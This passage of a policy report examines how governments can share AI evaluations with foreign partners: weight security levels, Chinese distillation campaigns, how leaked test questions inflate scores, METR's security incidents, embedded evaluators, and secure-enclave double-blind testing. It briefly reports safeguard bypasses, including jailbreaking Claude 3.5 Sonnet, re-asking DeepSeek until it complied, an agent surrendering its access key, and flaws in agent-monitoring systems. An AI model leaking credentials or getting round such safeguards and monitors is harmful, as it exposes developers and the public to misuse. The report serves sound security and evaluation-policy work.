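Under this approach, when the American laboratory brings a water filter to a joint project, the Chinese institute signs a contract that lets the Americans use any improvement. If the institute later refuses, the laboratory can rely on the contract as well as on a diplomatic agreement. But until China changed its import rules in 2019, a Chinese court might have declined to enforce a contract that contradicted them, so the contract did not reliably protect the laboratory. Cohen credits the American case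 at the World Trade Organization for that change. The science agreement gave the United States no comparable way to put pressure on Beijing.

The underlying problem was that the science ministry, which negotiated the agreement, could not cancel rules that its superiors in the State Council had issued and the commerce ministry administered. The agreement was also not a treaty that could override domestic law. Cohen also thinks the Americans should have checked that the terms were lawful in China. He points out that foreign negotiators often find it much easier to win a ministry's approval than the State Council's, which may explain why they settle for the ministry's.

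The 2024 text may have reopened the gap, because its Chinese version subjects joint work to lower-ranking rules than the English version does. Cohen himself says such rules do not bind Chinese courts, so an American partner with a good contract might still win a lawsuit. But a Chinese laboratory would probably follow the rules anyway, and few American scientists would sue in China over a filter.

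The agreement is not a treaty in the United States either, and American export controls would take precedence over a promise of access. In the current AI dialogue, the Chinese side is led by He Lifeng, a vice-premier. Because he sits on the State Council, a promise from him should carry more weight with other ministries than one from the science ministry, but they would still need written instructions to implement it.

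### Who enforces the terms

Complaints would naturally go to the agreement's joint commission, which includes senior officials from both countries' technical agencies. The heads of the White House science office and the Chinese science ministry typically lead a full meeting every two years. That may be soon enough for a dispute over a fossil but too slow for one over AI, since an AI company can release several models between meetings.

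If talks fail, a government can stop cooperating. A threat to end the whole agreement is not very credible, because the United States would also lose things it wants, such as flu data. Under the 2024 terms, American officials can instead terminate a single project, according to R&D World. Ending a project limits further losses but does not recover what the partner has already learned.

Reciprocity has the same limit. If China stopped sending ocean data, the US ocean agency could hold back its own, and this might work because both also want next year's data. It would not work against a laboratory that had already received the one thing it wanted. Partners who don't trust each other should therefore exchange material in instalments, so that each still has something to lose.

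Enforcement also requires someone to know what the government has agreed to. A 2002 law required the State Department to track its science arrangements with China, and several agencies to report to Congress every two years on how the agreement benefited China's economy and military. Congress repealed the reporting requirement in 2016. Ten years later, the House committee asked whether any central tracking system existed. The State Department answered in May 2026 that it had a way of tracking sub-agreements but each agency decided which to report.

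In June the House Oversight Committee asked GAO to investigate and establish how many sub-agreements with China there were. The Congressional Research Service had only an estimate. A government that can't list its own agreements will struggle to notice when a partner breaks one. That same month, GAO published *State Should Improve Timeliness and Completeness of Reporting to Congress* (2026), a wider review of how the State Department reports international agreements to Congress.

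The State Department has lost most of the people who handled science agreements. Its Office of Science and Technology Cooperation had about 20 staff, who negotiated these agreements and reviewed those that other agencies wanted to sign, according to McKenzie (2025), in *State Department Poised to Close S&T Cooperation Office*. The department closed the office in July 2025. It had planned to give the work to its cyber bureau, but laid off people there on the same day. FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated* reports that some of the office's staff had been handing over their duties to colleagues who were then laid off too. A spokesperson said the department was retaining mission-critical work and moving it elsewhere.

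The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of State* still gives the secretary primary responsibility for overseeing all major science agreements, and its *International Science and Technology Cooperation Act of 2016* provides for a coordinating body that the State Department and the White House science office chair jointly. Neither law ensures that there are staff who remember why an agreement contains a particular clause.

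McKenzie listed Japan and Singapore, both members of the Network, among the countries whose science agreements with the United States were due to expire within 12 to 18 months. Some of those agreements renew automatically, but the US agreement with China does not, so the United States will have to negotiate again before August 2029. Before using the Japanese agreement for joint AI tests, CAISI should check that the agreement is still in force and find out who answers questions about it.

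### Applying this to AI tests

Patents matter little for AI testing, though they have dominated the argument over China. An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, and the law then stops others from using it without permission. A list of test questions about nerve agents is not an invention, and its author wants to keep it secret. Testers mostly have to rely on trade secrets, copyright and control over publication.

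Trade secret law protects information only while it stays secret. If a Chinese institute passed a British hacking test to a Chinese developer, Britain might have a claim against the institute, but no court could undo the disclosure. A contract could at least provide compensation for a breach. The UK government's *UK-China Research & Innovation Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2021) describes a model contract in English and Chinese that does so and lets the parties choose between Chinese courts and arbitration. This is stronger than the science agreement, under which a side that expects to lose can refuse arbitration. Compensation could pay for a new test, but it would not help much if the old one had shown someone how to attack a hospital.

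Copyright protects the wording of a question but not the knowledge behind it. An institute could use it to make a website take down a copied test set, but a developer who rewrote all 500 questions might not infringe it. Terms like those of the 2018 annex let each government copy and distribute reports that come directly from joint work, so the institute could also give its rights away by accident. If British testers put their questions in an appendix to a joint report, the other government could argue that it may distribute those too.

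Control over publication therefore has to come first. The annex's usual six-month delay gives an inventor time to apply for a patent, but AI testers need a delay that lasts until the developer has fixed the weakness. They need to agree on it before the test starts, because the science agreement otherwise lets either side publish.

The Clean Energy Research Center's experience suggests that AI companies will rarely share background property, even under good terms. American energy companies rarely shared theirs, and AI companies have at least as much to lose. Almost everything valuable in an AI test is background property: the company's model, the institute's questions, and the prompting methods that testers developed earlier. The battery researchers are a more promising example, because two institutes that exchanged records from tests of a downloadable model would lose little if either broke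 the terms.

Breaches will also be harder to spot than they were in energy research. A company that copies a battery has to sell it, so the inventor can buy one and take it apart. A developer who trains a model on a secret test gets a higher score, which looks the same as real improvement in the model.

CAISI could first send a Chinese institute a harmless test that it already planned to retire, with a few invented facts that appear in no other copy. If a Chinese model later reproduced those facts, CAISI would have good reason to stop sharing tests, and it would have lost only one it no longer needed. If no model did, CAISI would have learned less, because a partner that keeps its word over a test of little value may still break it over a more valuable one.

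## How leaked model weights and leaked evaluation data differ

A leak would do CAISI little harm if it exposed only a test that CAISI was about to retire. If someone steals the weights of an AI company's best model, neither the company nor its government can get them back. A clause protecting "sensitive information" would cover both tests and weights, but they need different protection because a thief gains different things from each.

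### What a thief gains from weights

The weights hold the result of the whole training run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the structure that the weights fit into. RAND estimated the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

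Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's supervision. The company behind a closed model can monitor its use, block dangerous requests and ban customers, but it can do none of this when the model runs on someone else's computers. The model may still refuse harmful requests because its developer trained it to, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute. The company loses its investment, and the public may suffer greater harm, because a criminal could use the copy to attack hospitals or banks anywhere.

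RAND counted one earlier leak of a leading model, or arguably two. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks apparently came through people the companies had trusted with access, and a company would have to extend the same trust to a government that asked for a copy of its weights.

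Weights are harder to steal because they are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which takes about 2.2 hours to copy over a connection that carries one gigabit per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than nine days, and the security staff have a good chance of noticing. A thief who removes a disk avoids the limit, so the company has to guard the building too.

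Unlike model weights, a test set is too small for its size to protect it. Five hundred questions of 2,000 characters each make a file of about one megabyte, which fits in an email, and an engineer could photograph the best questions with a phone.

### How much time a theft would save

Stolen weights are worth less if a model nearly as good is free. AISI's study compares the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a longer attack against a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

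If a criminal gang had stolen Opus 4.6 on the day of its release, it could have downloaded a model with similar skill on short tasks for free by June. The theft would have gained the gang only about four months, so most gangs would do better to wait for the free model.

The estimate covers only hacking. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the closed models than they look. The larger uncertainty is about newer models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat them. If the usual gap had applied, an open model would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and November. The July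 test of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI suggests that catching up will be harder, since the model beat GLM-5.2 but was still significantly below the newest closed models, according to Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank.

The weights of an unreleased model would be worth the most to a thief. Nobody outside the company can pay to use the model, and open models lag further behind it than behind released models.

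AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and a theft takes that time away. The thief's lead over people using free models may last only months, but the damage can last longer. A stolen model that can break into a hospital's old software can still do so a year later if the hospital is still running that software.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and officials working on national security, and graded protection by the strongest attacker it would probably stop:

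1. Security level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs.
2. SL2 stops professional hackers who try their luck without investing much in one target.
3. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders.
4. SL4 stops routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies.
5. SL5 could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

The last two differ in how badly a state wants the weights. An agency that attacks hundreds of companies a year spends little on each, while an agency with orders to get one model may recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery and keep trying for years. RAND's report identifies 38 distinct ways to get at weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

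Developers have adopted the levels unevenly. Google DeepMind's safety framework has used them since 2025 to recommend how well the company should guard models with particular dangerous abilities. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that no company publicly states its level, so the guess is weak evidence. If it is right, a determined state could probably steal most of the leading models.

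Work on SL5, the highest security level, is at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first version of a detailed standard for data centres, and IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a national programme to reach SL5, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Neither is evidence that any company has reached SL5.

If a developer at SL3 sends its weights to an institute at SL2, the weights are only as safe as the institute's computers. Governments that share models should therefore require the recipient to meet at least the sender's level, and someone independent should confirm this before the transfer. Few institutes could afford SL4, so most should not hold the weights of leading closed models. They also seldom need to. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted read access to its weights, and that a company can offer an interface that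 resists copying.

The levels originally covered little besides weights, but RAND has since extended them to "algorithmic insights", the know-how that makes training more efficient. RAND considers these insights harder to protect than weights because they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and many people in a company know parts of them. A visiting tester who never accesses the weights might still learn some.

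### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can also gain much of a model's ability without breaking into any systems. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many requests, collects its answers and trains another model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller ones that cost less to run. It becomes contentious when the strong model belongs to a competitor that forbids it.

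On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly got around the American companies' regional restrictions through a grey market of proxy services known as "transfer stations", and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

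Anthropic had made a similar accusation against three Chinese laboratories. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to look like those of busy customers.

China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless. It said AI companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry has a point that American companies use distillation too. Thinking Machines, an American company, generated early training data with models including China's Kimi K2.5, according to a South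 China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). But the cases are not equivalent, because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that Thinking Machines could run without fake accounts.

The American advisory is detailed about which models the companies allegedly copied, but gives the public little evidence to check. Some of its dates are odd. It says that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. It also says that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June 2026 and again from 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out in mid-July. Moonshot could have gathered the data in time, since developers often add this kind of training at the end, but it would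 have had to work fast. These oddities are a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, but they don't undermine the general accusation, which several companies have made independently.

Distillation gives a rival less than stealing the weights does. The rival still has to build and train a model, and the resulting imitation is usually better at the tasks the rival asked the original about than at others. The rival can only copy models it can query, so an unreleased model is safe from distillation until somebody gets an account. The owner can also block further requests, although it can't retrieve the answers already given.

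Shared evaluation data could be used for distillation, because a tester's records contain the model outputs that distillation relies on. Some foreign buyers purchase logs of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware, and an institute's logs could be large enough to interest them. In its July study, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for each of five attempts at 70 tasks, and up to 100 million for each of ten runs on the simulated network. A model that used the full allowance would leave records of nearly 1.9 billion tokens. Much of that would be the model re-reading its own earlier work, so the useful part would be far smaller, but it would contain a leading model's best efforts at difficult tasks. Records that include the model's private reasoning would be especially useful, since the agencies list extracting such reasoning among the more advanced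 tactics.

The agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copier learns from poor answers. This could also affect a foreign institute that tests a model through an ordinary account, because it too sends unusual requests in huge numbers. If the company mistook the institute for a copier, the institute would unknowingly measure a deliberately worsened model. Institutes should therefore register their accounts with the developer and get a written promise that it will not alter the answers.

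### How a leak spoils a test

Leaked evaluation data can do four kinds of harm, and the mildest is to make a test useless. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems on a test, but its training data included the answers to 30% of them. The model gets that 30% right from memory and solves 40% of the remaining 70%, which adds 28 points, so it scores 58%.

If a share *m* of the questions has leaked and the true score is *t*, the observed score is *m* + (1 − *m*) × *t*. This assumes that the model recalls every leaked answer and that the leaked questions are as hard as the others. An evaluator who knew that 30% had leaked could calculate that an observed score of 58% meant a true score of 40%. Usually nobody knows the share. If it could be anything from 10% to 40%, the true score behind an observed 58% could be anywhere from 30% to 53%.

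The consequences of leaked test questions depend on what the test measures. A leak can make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of hacking skill, and a government may then restrict it without good reason. If the test measures whether a model refuses to help build weapons, a developer could train it to refuse the leaked requests, and a model that refuses 40% of such requests would appear to refuse 58%. The second error is worse, because people would rely on a safeguard that fails more often than they think. This can happen without anyone cheating, since public test questions tend to end up in training data.

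The owner of leaked evaluation data can repair most of the damage by writing new questions, but can no longer compare new models with old ones. AISI used 70 of its 96 short tasks in July because it had already run those on earlier models. If the 70 leaked, AISI could replace them, but it would have to run every older model on the replacements to rebuild the trend, which may be impossible for models that companies have withdrawn from service.

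### Keeping test questions private

New questions can also reveal whether old ones have leaked. In 2024 researchers at the American company Scale AI wrote new school maths problems to match a popular public test. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading ones showed little or no drop. In the earlier example, a model that scored 58% on the old test would score about 40% on the new one. With 100 questions on each test, a gap that large would seldom occur by chance.

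Many evaluators now keep some or all of their questions private, as the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends, but several organisations may still see a private test. The research group Epoch AI doesn't publish most of the problems in FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics, but OpenAI paid for the test and received most of the questions and answers. Epoch AI then kept back about 50 problems that OpenAI had not seen, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the others. A verbal promise may well have been enough between those two organisations, but governments that jointly pay for a test should write down who may read it and withhold part of it from all developers, including those in their own countries.

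For biological weapons, some researchers publish safer substitute questions. Li and colleagues (2024) released 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons in *The WMDP Benchmark*, after removing those they considered too sensitive. The published questions measure knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. This makes them safe to share, even between rivals, but a high score is weaker evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon. Stronger evidence still requires questions that would belong in the Frontier Model Forum's most restricted tier.

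Hacking tests allow a similar compromise. AISI published the number of tasks at each difficulty level, the skills they involve and how often each model succeeded. It also said its simulated network had about 20 computers in four sections. A partner can use this information to judge how hard the test was without receiving a working copy.

### Questions, methods and results that are dangerous in themselves

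Some evaluation data is dangerous apart from its use in testing models. A good test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent needs an answer key, and that key is partly a set of instructions. If it leaks, someone could use it to attack people, and the institute can't undo the leak, just as a company can't recall leaked weights. The instructions also stay useful for much longer than a model does. A correct recipe for a poison will still be correct in 50 years, whereas GLM-5.2 caught up with Opus 4.6 in four months.

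A leaked recipe is still a narrower loss than leaked weights, because it helps with only one weapon. A capable model can adapt its advice to a person's equipment and answer questions when a step goes wrong. Someone with both could do more than with either alone, because they could use the answer key to train away the model's refusals and check its advice.

Leaked elicitation techniques can help criminals as well as rival developers, and some stay valuable much longer than others. A prompt that gets past one version of a safeguard may stop working when the developer fixes the safeguard, while a general method of breaking hard tasks into steps could improve models for years. Some techniques are too obvious to be worth hiding. AISI openly reported, for example, that it got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks by asking again a few times.

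Results can also show an attacker where defences are weak. AISI published a chart of how far each model got through the 32 steps of its simulated attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Publishing this is harmless because the network is invented, but an attacker could use the same chart for a real hospital to see which steps a free model can handle and where to bring in a human expert. The hospital can fix this kind of leak by closing the holes, which makes the result no longer useful to attackers, but until then it is exposed because of the testers' mistake.

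### Break-ins at a testing organisation

Thieves already target evaluators. METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported two security incidents from earlier that year. In March an attacker found a researcher's web application that a programming error had left open to the internet. The attacker asked the application's AI agent for its access key, and the agent gave it. Over three weeks the attacker used up about $600,000 worth of free credits that the developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use models heavily.

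The key gave access only to public models, and METR cancelled it as soon as it found the problem. The attacker got three weeks of free use, a loss that the developer can measure and stop. If the attacker had copied a model's weights, METR could not have cancelled access. This is a good reason for institutes to prefer accounts to copies, even though an account failed in this case.

In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to leading models, began probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to search its database of test records. An independent researcher found the fault and reported it, and METR believes the hackers never exploited it. METR's rules required sensitive records to be kept separately, but a few records from non-public models had been put in the database by mistake.

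METR sorts its data into four classes, from least to most sensitive: published material; unpublished results from public models; results from private models and any records of a model's hidden reasoning; and a company's own secrets, such as its training methods and release dates. It also uses six levels, from public to a small closed group, to decide which of its staff may know something (METR, 2026).

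Government institutes could borrow METR's classes, but they should also classify records by what a reader could do with them. METR's classes depend mostly on how secret the model is, so an unpublished answer about nerve agents from a public chatbot would fall into the second-lowest class unless METR made an exception.

### When the result is the secret

Results can be valuable to a rival even if they contain no test questions or dangerous instructions. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR saw scores for unreleased models and figures on how efficiently the company trained them and how much computing power it used, and it interviewed about 15 key staff, according to METR's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic,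 which had the right to remove anything not already public.

The published version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), keeps the main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed.

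If a report showed that one training change had produced most of the gain, a competitor would know where to put its researchers, even without learning how to make the change. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

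Both of McCandlish's reasons are plausible, but both favor removing material, and outsiders can't tell which one decided any particular cut. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a strong interest in what the report revealed. The terms METR had negotiated limit this problem because they let it disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the conclusion rests largely on evidence they can't see. Under an ordinary confidentiality clause, they might have received a shorter report that looked complete.

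Governments could adopt the same terms when sharing results with each other. If CAISI sent Britain a report on a company's model, the company could remove its secrets, but CAISI would mark every gap and state which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. The two governments could also let a few cleared British officials read the full version in Washington without taking notes. This would carry some risk, because officials remember what they read and one sentence about training can be more valuable than a thousand pages of logs, but it would let Britain check a finding it might have to act on.

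### Suitable terms for each item

The comparison supports different terms for different items, even when they come from the same test:

| Item | What a thief gains, and who suffers | Can the owner undo a leak? | How long the secret matters | Suitable terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed model | The whole model without its supervision; the developer and anyone the thief attacks | No | Months as a lead over free models; longer as a means of attack | Don't transfer by default; if a transfer is essential, the recipient matches the developer's security level |
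| Account or access key | Use of the model until someone notices; mainly the developer | Yes, by cancelling it, but not for answers already given | Until cancellation | Named users, spending limits and alerts; unaltered answers for registered testers |
| Ordinary test questions and answers | A higher score than the model deserves; everyone who relies on the test | Mostly, by writing new ones, but comparisons with old models suffer | Until the owner retires the test | No training on them; a reserve that no developer sees; written rules on who may read them |
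| Dangerous tasks and answer keys | Knowledge that helps with an attack; the public | No | Possibly decades | Named readers at a secure site, no copies; share a description or safe substitute instead |
| Elicitation techniques | Better performance from a rival's models, or a way past safeguards; developers and the public | Only where a developer can repair the safeguard | From days to years | Developer first; allies case by case; rivals only for techniques already public |
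| Recorded outputs | Training material for an imitation, and sometimes dangerous answers; the developer and the public | No | Until better models are freely available, or longer for dangerous answers | Share extracts; remove hidden reasoning and dangerous passages; ban training on them |
| Results about weak defences | A guide to where to attack; the owner of the weak system | Yes, by repairing the weakness | Until the repair | Immediate private warning to whoever can repair it; wider release afterwards |
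| Results that reveal how a company trains models | A shortcut for competitors; the developer, and the public if risks grow faster | No | Until competitors find out for themselves | Publish the conclusion; mark every redaction; full version for a few cleared readers |

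## Whether a model can be tested without being handed over

The safest joint test would be one in which neither the weights nor the questions change hands, because a recipient can't leak what it never receives. Suppose the AI Security Institute in London wants to put 500 secret questions about nerve agents to an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic won't send the weights, because thieves might steal them from the institute. The institute doesn't want Anthropic to see the questions, because they could end up in training data. Germany's BSI can't see the model or the test, but wants to know that the score the institute reports is real.

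When a developer wants to keep its model's weights private and an outside evaluator wants to keep its test secret, the evaluator usually gives up that secrecy. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights just to keep a test secret.

### Questions over the internet

The cheapest method is an ordinary account. The institute sends its questions to Anthropic's servers, reads the answers and pays for the tokens. It never sees the weights, but the servers receive every question in readable form. The institute can measure what the model does, but it can't look inside it or confirm which version answered. The BSI would have to trust both the institute and Anthropic, or get its own account and repeat the test.

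Anthropic could promise not to keep the questions. Trask and colleagues accept that such promises have long kept test questions confidential, but they worry about accidents. They cite a study that found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. That study used public maths tests, so it shows that leaks are common but doesn't show that companies break promises about private questions.

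### Questions without the safeguards

A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to explain how to make them. When the British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they got past its safeguards and received "answers that should have been prevented", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. If the safeguards had held, the testers could not have told whether the model was unable to answer or the safeguards were blocking its answers.

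Developers can supply a version of the model that refuses less, as several have done for CAISI, or let evaluators train the model further through an interface without seeing the weights. The Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, tested an early version of GPT-4. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said a reliable judgment would require testing the final version and doing its own further training.

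With this access, the institute can learn much more about what a criminal could do with stolen weights. However, it does not hide the test questions, and the developer has to build and protect a more dangerous version of its model. The attacker who used METR's access key for three weeks in 2026 reached only public models. The harm could have been much greater if the key had given access to a model without safeguards.

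### Evaluators inside the company

Some facts about a model don't show up in its answers, such as whether the company followed its own safety rules in training it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would report incidents, examine the training process as well as finished models, and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considered them essential for verifying any promise to slow down.

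Anthropic committed to the idea immediately. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

By mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks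 a redaction was justified.

These terms are stronger than those for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies could withdraw from that exercise at any point, and METR flagged redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

Access of this kind can reveal problems that an account would not. In early 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. But the evaluators see much confidential material, so the company relies on their discretion. The method also needs skilled people for weeks or months, and running secret test questions on the company's ordinary computers still exposes them.

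The companies also choose their evaluators. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September that includes independent outside audits. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Foreign governments may therefore find it hard to compare one company's audit with another's.

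### Could a foreign national do this job?

A model can probably be tested without being handed over, but not securely. CNA's account of METR's terms mentions no nationality requirement. The model's developer would still have to check the deemed export rules for the evaluator's country, but withholding the architecture from the evaluator reduces the legal risk.

Under the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, a British evaluator in the company's San Francisco office would have lost access to two models the same day. When the Commerce Department relaxed the order two weeks later, a British citizen working for METR could have regained access if METR was on the list of approved American organisations, but an official on loan from the AI Security Institute would have needed separate permission.

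The official would also report to a second employer. Before the official starts, the institute and Anthropic would need to agree on what the official may tell the British government, and whether the British government may pass it on to the German government.

A Chinese citizen would face far more resistance, both from the company's security staff and from the US government. China offers American evaluators no equivalent. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that the rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory.

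### How protected hardware works

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer also builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a report on the software it is running. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute could use an enclave like this:

1. They agree on the test code and on what will come out, for example a single score. Each can give the other a fake model or fake questions to practise with.
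2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but it gets no other special powers.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a report containing the public key and a hash of the software, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
4. Each side compares the hash with that of the software it agreed to. It also checks that the report includes a random number it has just chosen, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
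5. If everything matches, Anthropic encrypts the weights and the institute encrypts the questions, so that only this enclave can open them.
6. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the score and shuts down.

Anthropic may also want to hide some of the code that runs its model, but code the institute can't read might copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting the hidden code call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

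The BSI still needs proof of the score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a signed certificate that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. The enclave's operators publish the certificate in a public log. The BSI could then confirm that this model got this score on this test without seeing the model or the test.

### Three trials

OpenMined, the non-profit that now works with CAISI, ran the first trial with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes it as a small rehearsal with public material. Researchers at Cambridge built the *Attestable Audits* prototype the next year. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial with OpenMined, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the benchmark maker MLCommons and the non-profit evaluator AVERI.

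| Trial | Model | Test | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2, a public model from 2019 with at most 1.5 billion parameters | Five rows of a biology dataset | NVIDIA H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud | 28 minutes 3 seconds in all, of which 1 minute 11 seconds was transfer and computing |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Amazon enclave on ordinary processors | 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave |
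| Google DeepMind and partners, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size unpublished | Secret prompts from MLCommons and the Singapore institute, number unpublished | One NVIDIA H100 on Google's cloud | No measurement published |

In the 2024 trial, human steps took about 96% of the time. The participants were all on one call and had no secrets to protect, yet they needed almost half an hour to agree on and approve a tiny test. A real test would also involve lawyers. The outside researcher in the trial could see the model's full architecture, which a company would not normally allow.

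The Cambridge prototype was about 110 times slower than the graphics chip, and would take more than six days to generate a million tokens, compared with 83 minutes on the chip. It was also about 48 times as expensive, at $5.80 for 100,000 tokens instead of 12 cents. Most of the delay came from using ordinary processors, since running the model in the enclave was only about 10% slower than running it on the same number of processor cores without one. Schnabl and colleagues think a version on suitable graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about five times.

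They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions on a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics chip. Other differences in settings may explain part of that gap, but a government testing for dangerous knowledge needs to test a copy that performs as well as the original.

The Google trial was the first in which both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI used MLCommons prompts, never before given to a model, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, and the Singapore institute used its own prompts on content harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights and that Google could not see their prompts or the responses.

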